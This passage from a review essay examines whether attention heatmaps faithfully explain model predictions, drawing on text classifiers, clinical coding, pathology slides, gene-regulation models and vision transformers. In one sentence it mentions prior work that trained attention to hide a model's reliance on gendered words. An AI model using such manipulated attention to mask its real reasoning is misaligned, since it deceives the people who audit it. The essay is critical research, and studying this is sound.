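In the toy review "a dull film", whose correct label is negative, a disturbance of size 1 changes the words' attention scores from 0, 2 and 1 to 0.36, 1.19 and 1.46. "Film" then gets more attention than "dull", and the probability of "positive" rises from 0.06 to 0.14.

A model can learn to resist this in two ways. It can widen the gap between the scores so that "dull" stays ahead, which gives a cleaner heatmap. Or its encoder can copy the effect of "dull" into the hidden state at "film", so that it no longer matters which word gets the attention. That would make the heatmap a worse guide to which words matter.

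Kitada and Iyatomi's results point towards the first outcome. A variant that exaggerates differences between the scores performed best on nine of ten datasets, so it didn't generally reduce accuracy, and its attention correlated more strongly with gradients on all ten. But teaching a model to ignore small harmful changes doesn't answer Jain and Wallace's complaint that large changes to the weights had too little effect. Kitada and Iyatomi tested only recurrent models.

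In a follow-up, *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2021) extend the method to unlabelled texts by penalising any change in the prediction instead of an increase in error. They report better predictions on six datasets and closer agreement between attention and the words people had marked.

### Sparse attention

Softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so a heatmap of a long text always has some faint shading everywhere. Sparse alternatives remove it. Sparsemax picks the set of weights $p$ closest to the scores $e$:

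$$\text{sparsemax}(e) = \arg\min_{p} \lVert p - e \rVert^2$$

where the entries of $p$ must be non-negative and sum to 1. For the toy review, softmax turns the scores 0, 2 and 1 into weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Sparsemax turns them into 0, 1 and 0.

Sparse attention looks easier to read, but it is sparse over hidden states, and each hidden state in a BiLSTM draws on many words. Meister and colleagues found that sparse attention did not make it easier to identify the inputs that mattered. According to Bibal and colleagues' summary of that work, making the weights sparser generally lowered the agreement between attention and other explanation methods. A heatmap with one dark word may therefore be more misleading than one that shades many words, because it suggests a precision that the hidden states don't have.

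Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, tested sparsity in a setting without this mixing, where the relevant part of each input is known. Each input is a mosaic of nine small pictures. One shows a car, a plane or a bird, which the model has to identify. The other eight come from different categories and are irrelevant. The model scores each picture separately, uses the scores to compute a weighted average of the pictures, and classifies that average. The training data doesn't mark the relevant picture, but the researchers know which it is, so they can count how often it gets the highest weight. They also built a synthetic version that replaces the pictures with points in two-dimensional space.

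| Attention | Accuracy, pictures | Right segment, pictures | Accuracy, synthetic | Right segment, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 98.9% | 77.8% |
| Softmax with a penalty for spread-out weights | 94.8% | 80.0% | 99.1% | 77.3% |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 98.6% | 77.1% |
| Hard selection | 92.1% | 87.6% | 97.3% | 12.1% |

Even when the model did not mix information between positions, ordinary attention favoured an irrelevant picture in a fifth of the cases, although the model was 95% accurate. Sparsemax more than halved that error on the pictures without reducing accuracy, but brought no improvement on the synthetic data. The penalty made the weights sparser but not more correct. Sparsity seems to help in some cases where each position represents only its own input, a condition that the BiLSTM models in Meister and colleagues' study don't meet.

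### Why hard selection can still mislead

Hard selection goes further than sparse attention. One part of the model chooses a few words, and the classifier sees only those words. This seems to guarantee faithfulness, because the classifier can't use words it never receives. Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace, who had been on opposite sides of the debate in 2019, wrote a paper together on this kind of design in 2020, *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*.

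The guarantee covers the classifier but not the selector, which has read the whole input. Pandey and colleagues describe how this can go wrong. Suppose the selector always picks the car or the plane if there is one, but ranks birds below everything else. Whenever the mosaic contains a bird, the classifier receives an irrelevant picture, such as a deer. It can learn that anything other than a car or a plane means "bird", and it will always be right. The supposed reason for the answer "bird" is then a picture of a deer. Using synthetic data, Pandey and colleagues trained a soft-attention model that failed in this way. It was 100% accurate but gave the most attention to the right segment in only 67% of cases.

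Their most striking result for hard selection, 97.3% accuracy with the right segment chosen 12.1% of the time, can't be correct for the procedure they describe. The three classes are equally common, and the irrelevant segments are the same on average for all of them, so a classifier that sees an irrelevant segment can be right in at most a third of all cases. Even if it is always right in the 12.1% of cases where it sees the relevant segment, its accuracy can't exceed about 45%. Either one of the two figures or the description of the test must be wrong.

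Bai and colleagues found a clearer failure with text. They used L2X, a method that explains an existing model by choosing a few of its input words, ten for an IMDB review. During training, a second network tries to reproduce the existing model's output from those words. To evaluate the choice, they gave the ten words to the existing model, and its output stayed the same for 89.2% of the reviews.

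They then let the selector see the existing model's output before choosing, and the figure fell to 48.8%, even though the extra information should have made the task easier. The selector now often picked words such as "and", apparently as a signal of the answer that the second network had learned to use but the existing model could not. Random pretraining raised the figure to 97.1% and reweighting to 94.3%. On images of handwritten digits, random pretraining reached only 66.3%, while reweighting reached 99.8%. The second network learns little from a few random pixels because they rarely identify a digit, whereas a few random words often reveal the tone of a review.

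### Gates on what attention passes on

The most recent design keeps the attention weights and adds a second number to each. Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, argue that information can be relevant to a question without helping to answer it. Their models learn a gate $g_j$ for every item, between 0.05 and 1 by default, and multiply each term of the weighted sum by it:

$$h = \sum_j g_j\, \alpha_j\, v_j$$

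The gate depends on both the question and the item. The products $g_j \alpha_j$ don't have to sum to 1, so the model can scale down every item if none of them is useful.

To show the need for this, they removed every combination of the five most-attended items from the inputs of five ordinary trained models and computed exact Shapley values, which measure how much each item helped the prediction. The rank correlation between attention and Shapley value was between −0.08 and 0.09. In 44% to 54% of cases, the most-attended item made the prediction worse.

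These figures count against reading attention as a sign of good evidence. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness, because Yu and Ha measured help towards the correct answer. If a passage misled the model and received most of its attention, the attention would be faithful even though the passage was unhelpful. Comparing only the top five items also leaves out the many that received little attention, where a relationship would be easiest to see.

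The test of the gates used RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, and questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which annotators had marked the supporting sentences. The gates averaged 0.89 for supporting sentences and about 0.5 for distractors, although training did not use the annotators' marks. The ungated model had given the distractors slightly more attention than the supporting sentences. The average score for ranking sentences rose only from 0.911 to 0.914, where 1 means that a supporting sentence always comes first. This difference was smaller than the variation between training runs.

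The full design beat the original model in 27 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the 32 involved networks of events rather than text. But besides the learned gates, the design usually adds a new path from the attended items to the output. When both versions had this path, learned gates did better than gates fixed at 1 in 18 combinations and worse in 12, so much of the benefit came from the path.

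Yu and Ha present the gates as a way to improve predictions and don't test whether the gated weights explain those predictions better. The gates alone can't explain a prediction, since an item with a weight of 0.8 and a gate of 0.25 contributes as much as one with a weight of 0.25 and a gate of 0.8. A heatmap of each weight multiplied by its gate would be a reasonable candidate for an explanation, but it would still need an erasure test.

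### Does passing the test show faithfulness?

According to Bibal and colleagues, Moradi and colleagues (2021) trained a translation model with an extra loss term that penalises unfaithful attention. They defined faithfulness by three stress tests, which set the largest attention weight to zero, make all the weights equal, or shuffle them. Their method improved both the faithfulness score and the translations.

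A shortcut like the one with "A" and "B" would pass all three tests. Suppose again that a sentiment model attends to a comma in positive reviews and a full stop in negative ones, and that its other hidden states carry no evidence of sentiment. All three disturbances would usually ruin its predictions, so its attention would score very well even though the heatmap highlights only punctuation.

Sensitivity to the weights is therefore necessary for some uses of attention, but it isn't sufficient. This matters for the two remedies that change the hidden states, because much of their evidence comes from the shuffling test. Neither remedy trains on that test directly, but both target what their designers identified as the reason models fail it.

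A more independent test gives the Diversity LSTM some support. Mohankumar and colleagues trained a separate program to find a short set of words from which each model could still predict accurately. On SST, those words received 35% of the ordinary LSTM's attention and 62% of the Diversity LSTM's, even though the latter's sets were shorter. A model that signalled its answer through punctuation could also pass this test if it could predict correctly from the punctuation alone, but that is unlikely here because attention to punctuation had fallen.

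Other methods train attention to match the words that people highlight. Bibal and colleagues describe several that penalize the difference between the model's weights and a person's, and they consider this promising because it often improves accuracy too. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) continues this work and names plausibility as its aim. Because this training directly rewards agreement with people, better agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness. Pruthi and colleagues had used the same kind of penalty to hide a model's reliance on gendered words.

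A fairer test would use data built with known answers, as Pandey and colleagues did with their mosaics, and evaluate a method that had never trained on those answers. Tutek and Šnajder themselves asked for datasets in which the decisive words are known. Such a test would be most useful for transformers, for which there is the least evidence. Chrysostomou and Aletras improved an attention layer placed on top of BERT and left the attention inside BERT to future work. Bhardwaj and colleagues redesigned self-attention to make its weights unique, but they tested only one-layer models.

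## Why are attention heatmaps still used in medicine, science and vision, and do they hold up?

Researchers still use attention heatmaps mainly because the weights take almost no effort to produce and sometimes highlight what an expert would have. The heatmaps can direct a person to a relevant passage or a large tumour. There is much less evidence that they show why a model made its prediction, and in single-cell biology, simple statistics predict experimental results better than attention does.

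### What people want from the heatmaps

*What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) timed several explanation methods on a batch of 200 intensive-care records. Attention was the fastest at 0.4 seconds, but DeepLIFT took only 5 seconds. Integrated gradients took 126 seconds, and the paper's own method, FIT, took 353 seconds.

Attention heatmaps are also used to build trust. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) argues that doctors need to understand a system's decisions before they will trust it, and that marked regions could help pathologists work faster. Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, add that opaque models deter the staff who assign medical billing codes and are harder to get past regulators.

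These uses call for different evidence. A doctor who accepts a diagnosis because of a heatmap needs the heatmap to be faithful. A pathologist who only uses it to decide where to look first can judge the tissue independently, so the relevant measure is how many important regions the heatmap misses. A biologist choosing candidates for a laboratory experiment doesn't need faithfulness either, because the experiment will test them. The heatmap only has to suggest better candidates than a simpler method would.

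### RETAIN and patient histories

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) presented an influential model that predicts heart failure from a patient's earlier visits. Each visit is a list of codes, about three on average, for diagnoses, drugs and procedures.

The design avoids the mixing that makes BiLSTM heatmaps hard to read. RETAIN computes each visit's vector $v_j$ from that visit's codes alone. Two recurrent networks then read the visits from the latest to the earliest, but they only produce weights. One gives each visit an ordinary attention weight $\alpha_j$, and the other gives it a vector $\beta_j$ of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each entry of $v_j$. The model adds up the weighted visits:

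$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j \, (\beta_j \odot v_j)$$

The remaining steps are linear until the final conversion to a probability. If $u_k$ is the learned vector for code $k$ and $w$ holds the classifier's parameters, the contribution of that code in visit $j$ is

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j \, w^\top (\beta_j \odot u_k)$$

These contributions and a constant add up exactly to the model's score. The contributions can be negative, and Choi and colleagues plotted them instead of the raw attention weights. They also wrote that the largest $\alpha_j$ identify the visits that contribute to the prediction. This is not always true, because under their formula a visit with a large $\alpha_j$ contributes almost nothing if its $\beta_j$ is close to zero.

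RETAIN was as accurate as an ordinary recurrent network. Both had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.79 for logistic regression. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.)

The evidence for the model's interpretability came from one patient's record, which showed skin problems at first and heart problems later. The skin codes contributed little to the predicted risk of 24.7%. Reversing the order of the visits lowered the risk to 9.0%, and adding two heart drugs to the original record lowered it to 21.7%. Choi and colleagues took the last result as a sign that proper medication can reduce a patient's risk. But it only shows how the model responds to drug codes, and that response may reflect which patients get those drugs rather than the drugs' effects.

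Like Jain and Wallace's gradient measure, the formula holds the attention weights fixed, so it leaves out any influence a code has by changing those weights. Suppose an early visit records heart valve disease, with a score of 3 before attention, and a later visit records a drug, with a score of 0. If the early visit has an attention weight of 0.9, the total is 2.7. Without the drug code, the model might give the early visit a weight of only 0.5, for a total of 1.5. Removing the drug code would then lower the total by 1.2, even though the formula gives that code a contribution of 0.

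Tonekaboni and colleagues tested RETAIN on simulated data for which they knew the right answer. In the simplest task, the outcome changes at the first spike in one of three measurements. RETAIN's importance scores had an AUROC of 0.25 for finding that spike, while all seven other methods scored at least 0.92. However, RETAIN explains its own predictions and the other methods explain those of a separate network, so RETAIN may have scored lower because it learned the task less well.

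On two harder simulations, RETAIN scored 0.51 and 0.52, close to chance, but these results are weaker evidence against it. In at least one of them, the outcome at every moment depends on one measurement, but the answer key marks that measurement as important only when the system changes state. A method that correctly highlighted it throughout would lose points. Most of the other methods did little better than RETAIN, and FIT, which is designed to detect such changes, clearly scored highest.

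Real intensive-care records have no labels showing which observations matter, so Tonekaboni and colleagues removed the observations that each method ranked highest and measured how much this worsened the prediction of death. Removing the top 50 observations for each patient lowered AUROC by 0.03 for RETAIN and by between 0.06 and 0.13 for the other methods.

In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) found another problem in two patients with circulatory failure. RETAIN's importance values hardly varied, and they rose mostly after the failure had begun, too late to show what had led to it. Heatmaps from gradient methods changed sharply between consecutive measurements. However, Choi and colleagues had designed RETAIN for separate visits, and these records had a measurement every five minutes. Yadav and Subbian also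 judged the heatmaps by eye and expected them to change smoothly. This tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a faithful heatmap of a model that reacts late would also show high values late.

### Hospital notes and medical codes

Attention helps models that read hospital notes. In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, adding attention to an LSTM raised AUROC by 0.08 to 0.13 on five tasks, such as predicting readmission or death within a year. But the specific weights mattered much less, since shuffling them or replacing them with adversarial ones left the prediction unchanged in a large majority of cases.

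The same paper also replaced the learned attention weights in trained models with weights based on each word's coefficient in a logistic regression. AUROC changed by between −0.05 and +0.02, although the two sets of weights often differed a lot. These models seem to need weights that favour informative words, but several different choices of words work almost equally well.

In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) used attention to explain the billing codes that a hospital assigns to a patient's stay. Their model, CAML, reads a discharge summary and computes separate attention weights for each of 8,922 codes, so its highlights can differ from code to code, unlike those of an ordinary heatmap.

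A physician rated the highlights for 100 predicted codes. For each code, the physician saw one 14-word snippet from each of four methods, without knowing which method had chosen it, and marked those that adequately explained the code. One method used no prediction model and selected the words most similar to the code's official description.

Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) later repeated the comparison in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, with a classifier in place of the physician. They added linear models trained on word counts to imitate DR-CAML, a version of CAML that also learns from the code descriptions.

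| Source of the snippet | Physician: informative (of 100) | Physician: highly informative (of 100) | Classifier: informative (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 | 44 |
| DR-CAML's attention | not tested | not tested | 48 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 | 38 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 | 35 |
| Convolutional model without attention | 36 | 13 | not tested |
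| Linear imitation of DR-CAML | not tested | not tested | 65 |

The physician found fewer than half of the snippets chosen by CAML's attention informative, though Mullenbach and colleagues concluded that attention finds meaningful explanations. Word matching did equally well, but it had an advantage because the researchers left out the roughly 12% of cases in which it found no match. Since word matching never uses the model, it can't be faithful to it, so the ratings don't measure whether CAML's attention is faithful.

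The linear imitation did best, but its faithfulness is also uncertain. Wood-Doughty and colleagues showed that its outputs follow DR-CAML's fairly closely, with a Pearson correlation of 0.79, but two models can give similar outputs while relying on different words.

Current systems no longer rely on raw attention alone. Beckh and colleagues compared highlights produced by multiplying attention by a gradient score with passages that professional coders had marked as evidence. The best model highlighted at least one correct word in about 80% of cases, but exact matches were rare. Its designers had trained its attention on such passages, so some of this agreement came directly from training.

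The coders' markings were also an inconsistent standard. One team marked just enough evidence to justify each code, and another marked all the evidence in the document, so the first team's passages should have been included in the second's. This was true for only 55 of the 331 codes that both teams assigned to the same notes.

A highlight near the right passage is often good enough for a coder, who can read the passage and decide. Beckh and colleagues also found that the models were more likely to be wrong when they highlighted fewer words, so a coder could treat sparse highlighting as a reason to be careful. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, reported that their model predicted codes more accurately than people did, but concluded that using it still required professional coders, given the state of explanation methods.

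### Heatmaps of tissue slides

A digital slide of tissue is too large for a model to process at once, so pathology systems cut it into hundreds or tens of thousands of patches. A pretrained network turns each patch into a vector, and an attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors, exactly as in the text classifiers of 2019. Training uses one label per slide, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". A heatmap of the tissue then shows each patch's attention weight. *GCE-MIL* (2026) objects that this practice confuses accuracy with the quality of the evidence, because training optimises the weights only for accuracy.

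These heatmaps have one advantage over those for text. In the basic design, the network encodes each patch separately, so a patch's vector contains nothing from its neighbours. But, as with words, the attention weight is only one factor in a patch's contribution. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) notes that in nonlinear models, patches with little attention can still contribute substantially.

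Additive models, which Javed and colleagues proposed in 2022, deal with this by applying the classifier $\psi$ to each weighted patch before adding up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \psi(\alpha_i h_i)$$

Each patch then has its own contribution to each class, and a heatmap can show these contributions instead of the attention weights. The drawback is that the classifier can't respond to combinations of patches, although each patch's weight still depends on the others.

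The way researchers colour the heatmaps can also mislead. Many rescale the weights within each slide so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$a'_i = \frac{a_i - a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}$$

Suppose a slide has 10,000 patches with weights between 0.00009 and 0.00011. The most-attended patch gets only 10% more weight than the average patch, but after rescaling it has the strongest colour. A slide without a tumour will also have at least one patch with the strongest colour.

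*DTFD-MIL* (2022) compares heatmaps of this kind with expert labels on slides from CAMELYON16, a dataset of lymph nodes, some with breast cancer. The attention heatmaps of tumour-free slides always had strongly highlighted regions. When the researchers used the same model to compute a tumour probability for each patch, most of these regions correctly came out as negative. The false alarms were therefore at least partly due to displaying attention when the model contained better information.

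*A deep learning framework for efficient pathology image analysis* (2025) shows the effect of the colour scale more directly. When its heatmaps of two attention models used the same scale, one model's weights often looked almost uniform. *MI-Hyper* (November 2026) uses a more informative scale, multiplying each weight by the number of patches so that 1 means average attention. The patches in the earlier example would range from 0.9 to 1.1 on this scale.

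Attention heatmaps seem to be better at finding large tumours than the small ones pathologists most need help with. *Diagnose Like a Pathologist* (2023) compares the heatmaps of CLAM, a widely used attention model, with tumours that experts had outlined on CAMELYON16 slides. CLAM's attention covered most of the large metastases, but it also highlighted much healthy tissue and did poorly on very small metastases and isolated tumour cells. The paper proposes a competing model, and its comparison relies on a few example images. If the pattern holds more generally, a pathologist who examined only the highlighted regions could miss the tumours that are hardest to spot.

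A model could also attend to the tumour and still base its prediction on the surrounding tissue, so a heatmap that finds the tumour may not explain the prediction. The outlines are still a better test here than human highlights are for a film review, because whether a patch contains cancer is a matter of fact. Other tasks may have no such outlines. For example, some models predict a genetic mutation from the appearance of the tissue, and a pathologist may not know which region should reveal it.

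Nobody seems to have counted how many pathology papers include attention heatmaps or how many test them, but untested heatmaps are still easy to find. *MI-Hyper* shows maps for 16 tasks and notes that no expert annotations of the regions were available for its examples. In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), pathologists confirmed that the maps were consistent with tumour-relevant regions. The paper rightly presents this as qualitative evidence rather than validation, because a pathologist's approval shows only that a map is plausible. Nobody had altered the highlighted patches to see whether the prediction changed.

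### Attention between genes

Biologists have a use for attention that doesn't depend on faithfulness. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells, with genes in place of words. The papers that introduced them proposed using attention between genes to infer which genes regulate which others. A biologist could then test the strongest links in the laboratory.

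Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, compared such links with the results of experiments that turn down one gene at a time and measure which other genes change their activity. The table gives the AUROC of three ways of ranking the candidate genes in two types of human cell.

| Ranking | K562 (blood cancer cells) | RPE1 (retinal cells) |
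|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention to the gene that was turned down | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation with that gene's activity | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the candidate's own activity | 0.881 | 0.866 |

Attention did better than chance in both cell types, and clearly better than correlation in the retinal cells. But it did worse than correlation (0.55 against 0.65) in a third experiment, which turned genes up instead of down.

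Variance beat both, although it does not depend on which gene the experiment turned down and so produces the same list every time. It probably does well because some genes react to almost any disturbance. Kendiukhov then combined variance with two other simple properties of each candidate gene and got an AUROC of 0.895 in the blood cancer cells. Adding attention lowered the AUROC by 0.0004, so attention contributed no useful information about the particular pair of genes.

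This doesn't prove that attention contains no information about regulation because, as Kendiukhov points out, a gene can respond to an experiment without being a direct target of the altered gene. Attention also partly matched a database of known regulatory links, with an AUROC of 0.66 in the blood cancer cells. After a correction for how active and variable the genes were, this fell to 0.54, while the AUROC for correlation fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. Most of attention's agreement with the database therefore came from properties of single genes.

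Kendiukhov also removed the attention heads that best matched the database. Removing up to 50 of these heads, out of 324, had no significant effect on AUROC, while removing 20 random heads lowered it from 0.704 to 0.697. Kendiukhov concluded that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones.

That conclusion may be too strong. The starting AUROC of 0.704 is for attention in layer 13. If the AUROC after each removal was also measured in layer 13, removing heads in later layers could not have changed it. This would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left it unchanged. Kendiukhov found the signal for known regulation mainly in late layers, so many of the best-matching heads may have been too late in the network to affect the score, while a random selection would include early heads.

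The comparison with variance doesn't have this problem, and it matters more to a laboratory. Biologists can get hypotheses from attention, but they can also get them from a list of highly variable genes, and they can't learn much from either about what a particular gene controls.

### Object-shaped maps in vision

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each one as a token, so a 224-by-224-pixel image with 16-by-16-pixel patches becomes 196 tokens. The model classifies the image from an extra token that attends to the patches, and the usual heatmap shows how much that token attends to each patch in the last layer. DINO, a 2021 vision transformer trained on images without labels, made these heatmaps popular because its heatmaps often traced the outline of the main object.

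An attention map that outlines an object can help separate it from its background, and researchers can check the outline against hand-drawn ones. The outline is weaker evidence of how the model classified the object. A map that covers a whole dog doesn't show whether the model recognised the breed from the ears or the coat, and the model could produce the same map but name the wrong breed.

Larger models also produced maps with bright spots in empty background, such as a patch of sky. Darcet and colleagues (2024) found that the tokens at these spots had lost much of the information about their own part of the image and carried information about the whole image. The models appeared to be reusing uninformative patches as storage. Giving the models a few extra tokens for this purpose removed the bright spots.

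The attention weights correctly showed which tokens the model attended to. But those tokens, like the hidden states of a BiLSTM, no longer represented the locations where the heatmap displayed them.

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, accept that attention weights don't directly determine a model's output. They argue that a good explanation should still use the mechanisms at the centre of the model, and they combine attention with Shapley values. They first multiply each attention weight by its gradient, set negative gradients to zero, and average over all layers and heads. If $m_i$ is the resulting score between the classification token and patch $i$, their simplest version defines the payoff of a set of patches $S$ as

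$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} m_i$$

Adding patch $i$ to any set raises this payoff by exactly $m_i$, so its Shapley value is also $m_i$, the score the calculation started with. In this version, any improvement over raw attention must therefore come from the gradients, and the maps need the same tests as those from any other attribution method.
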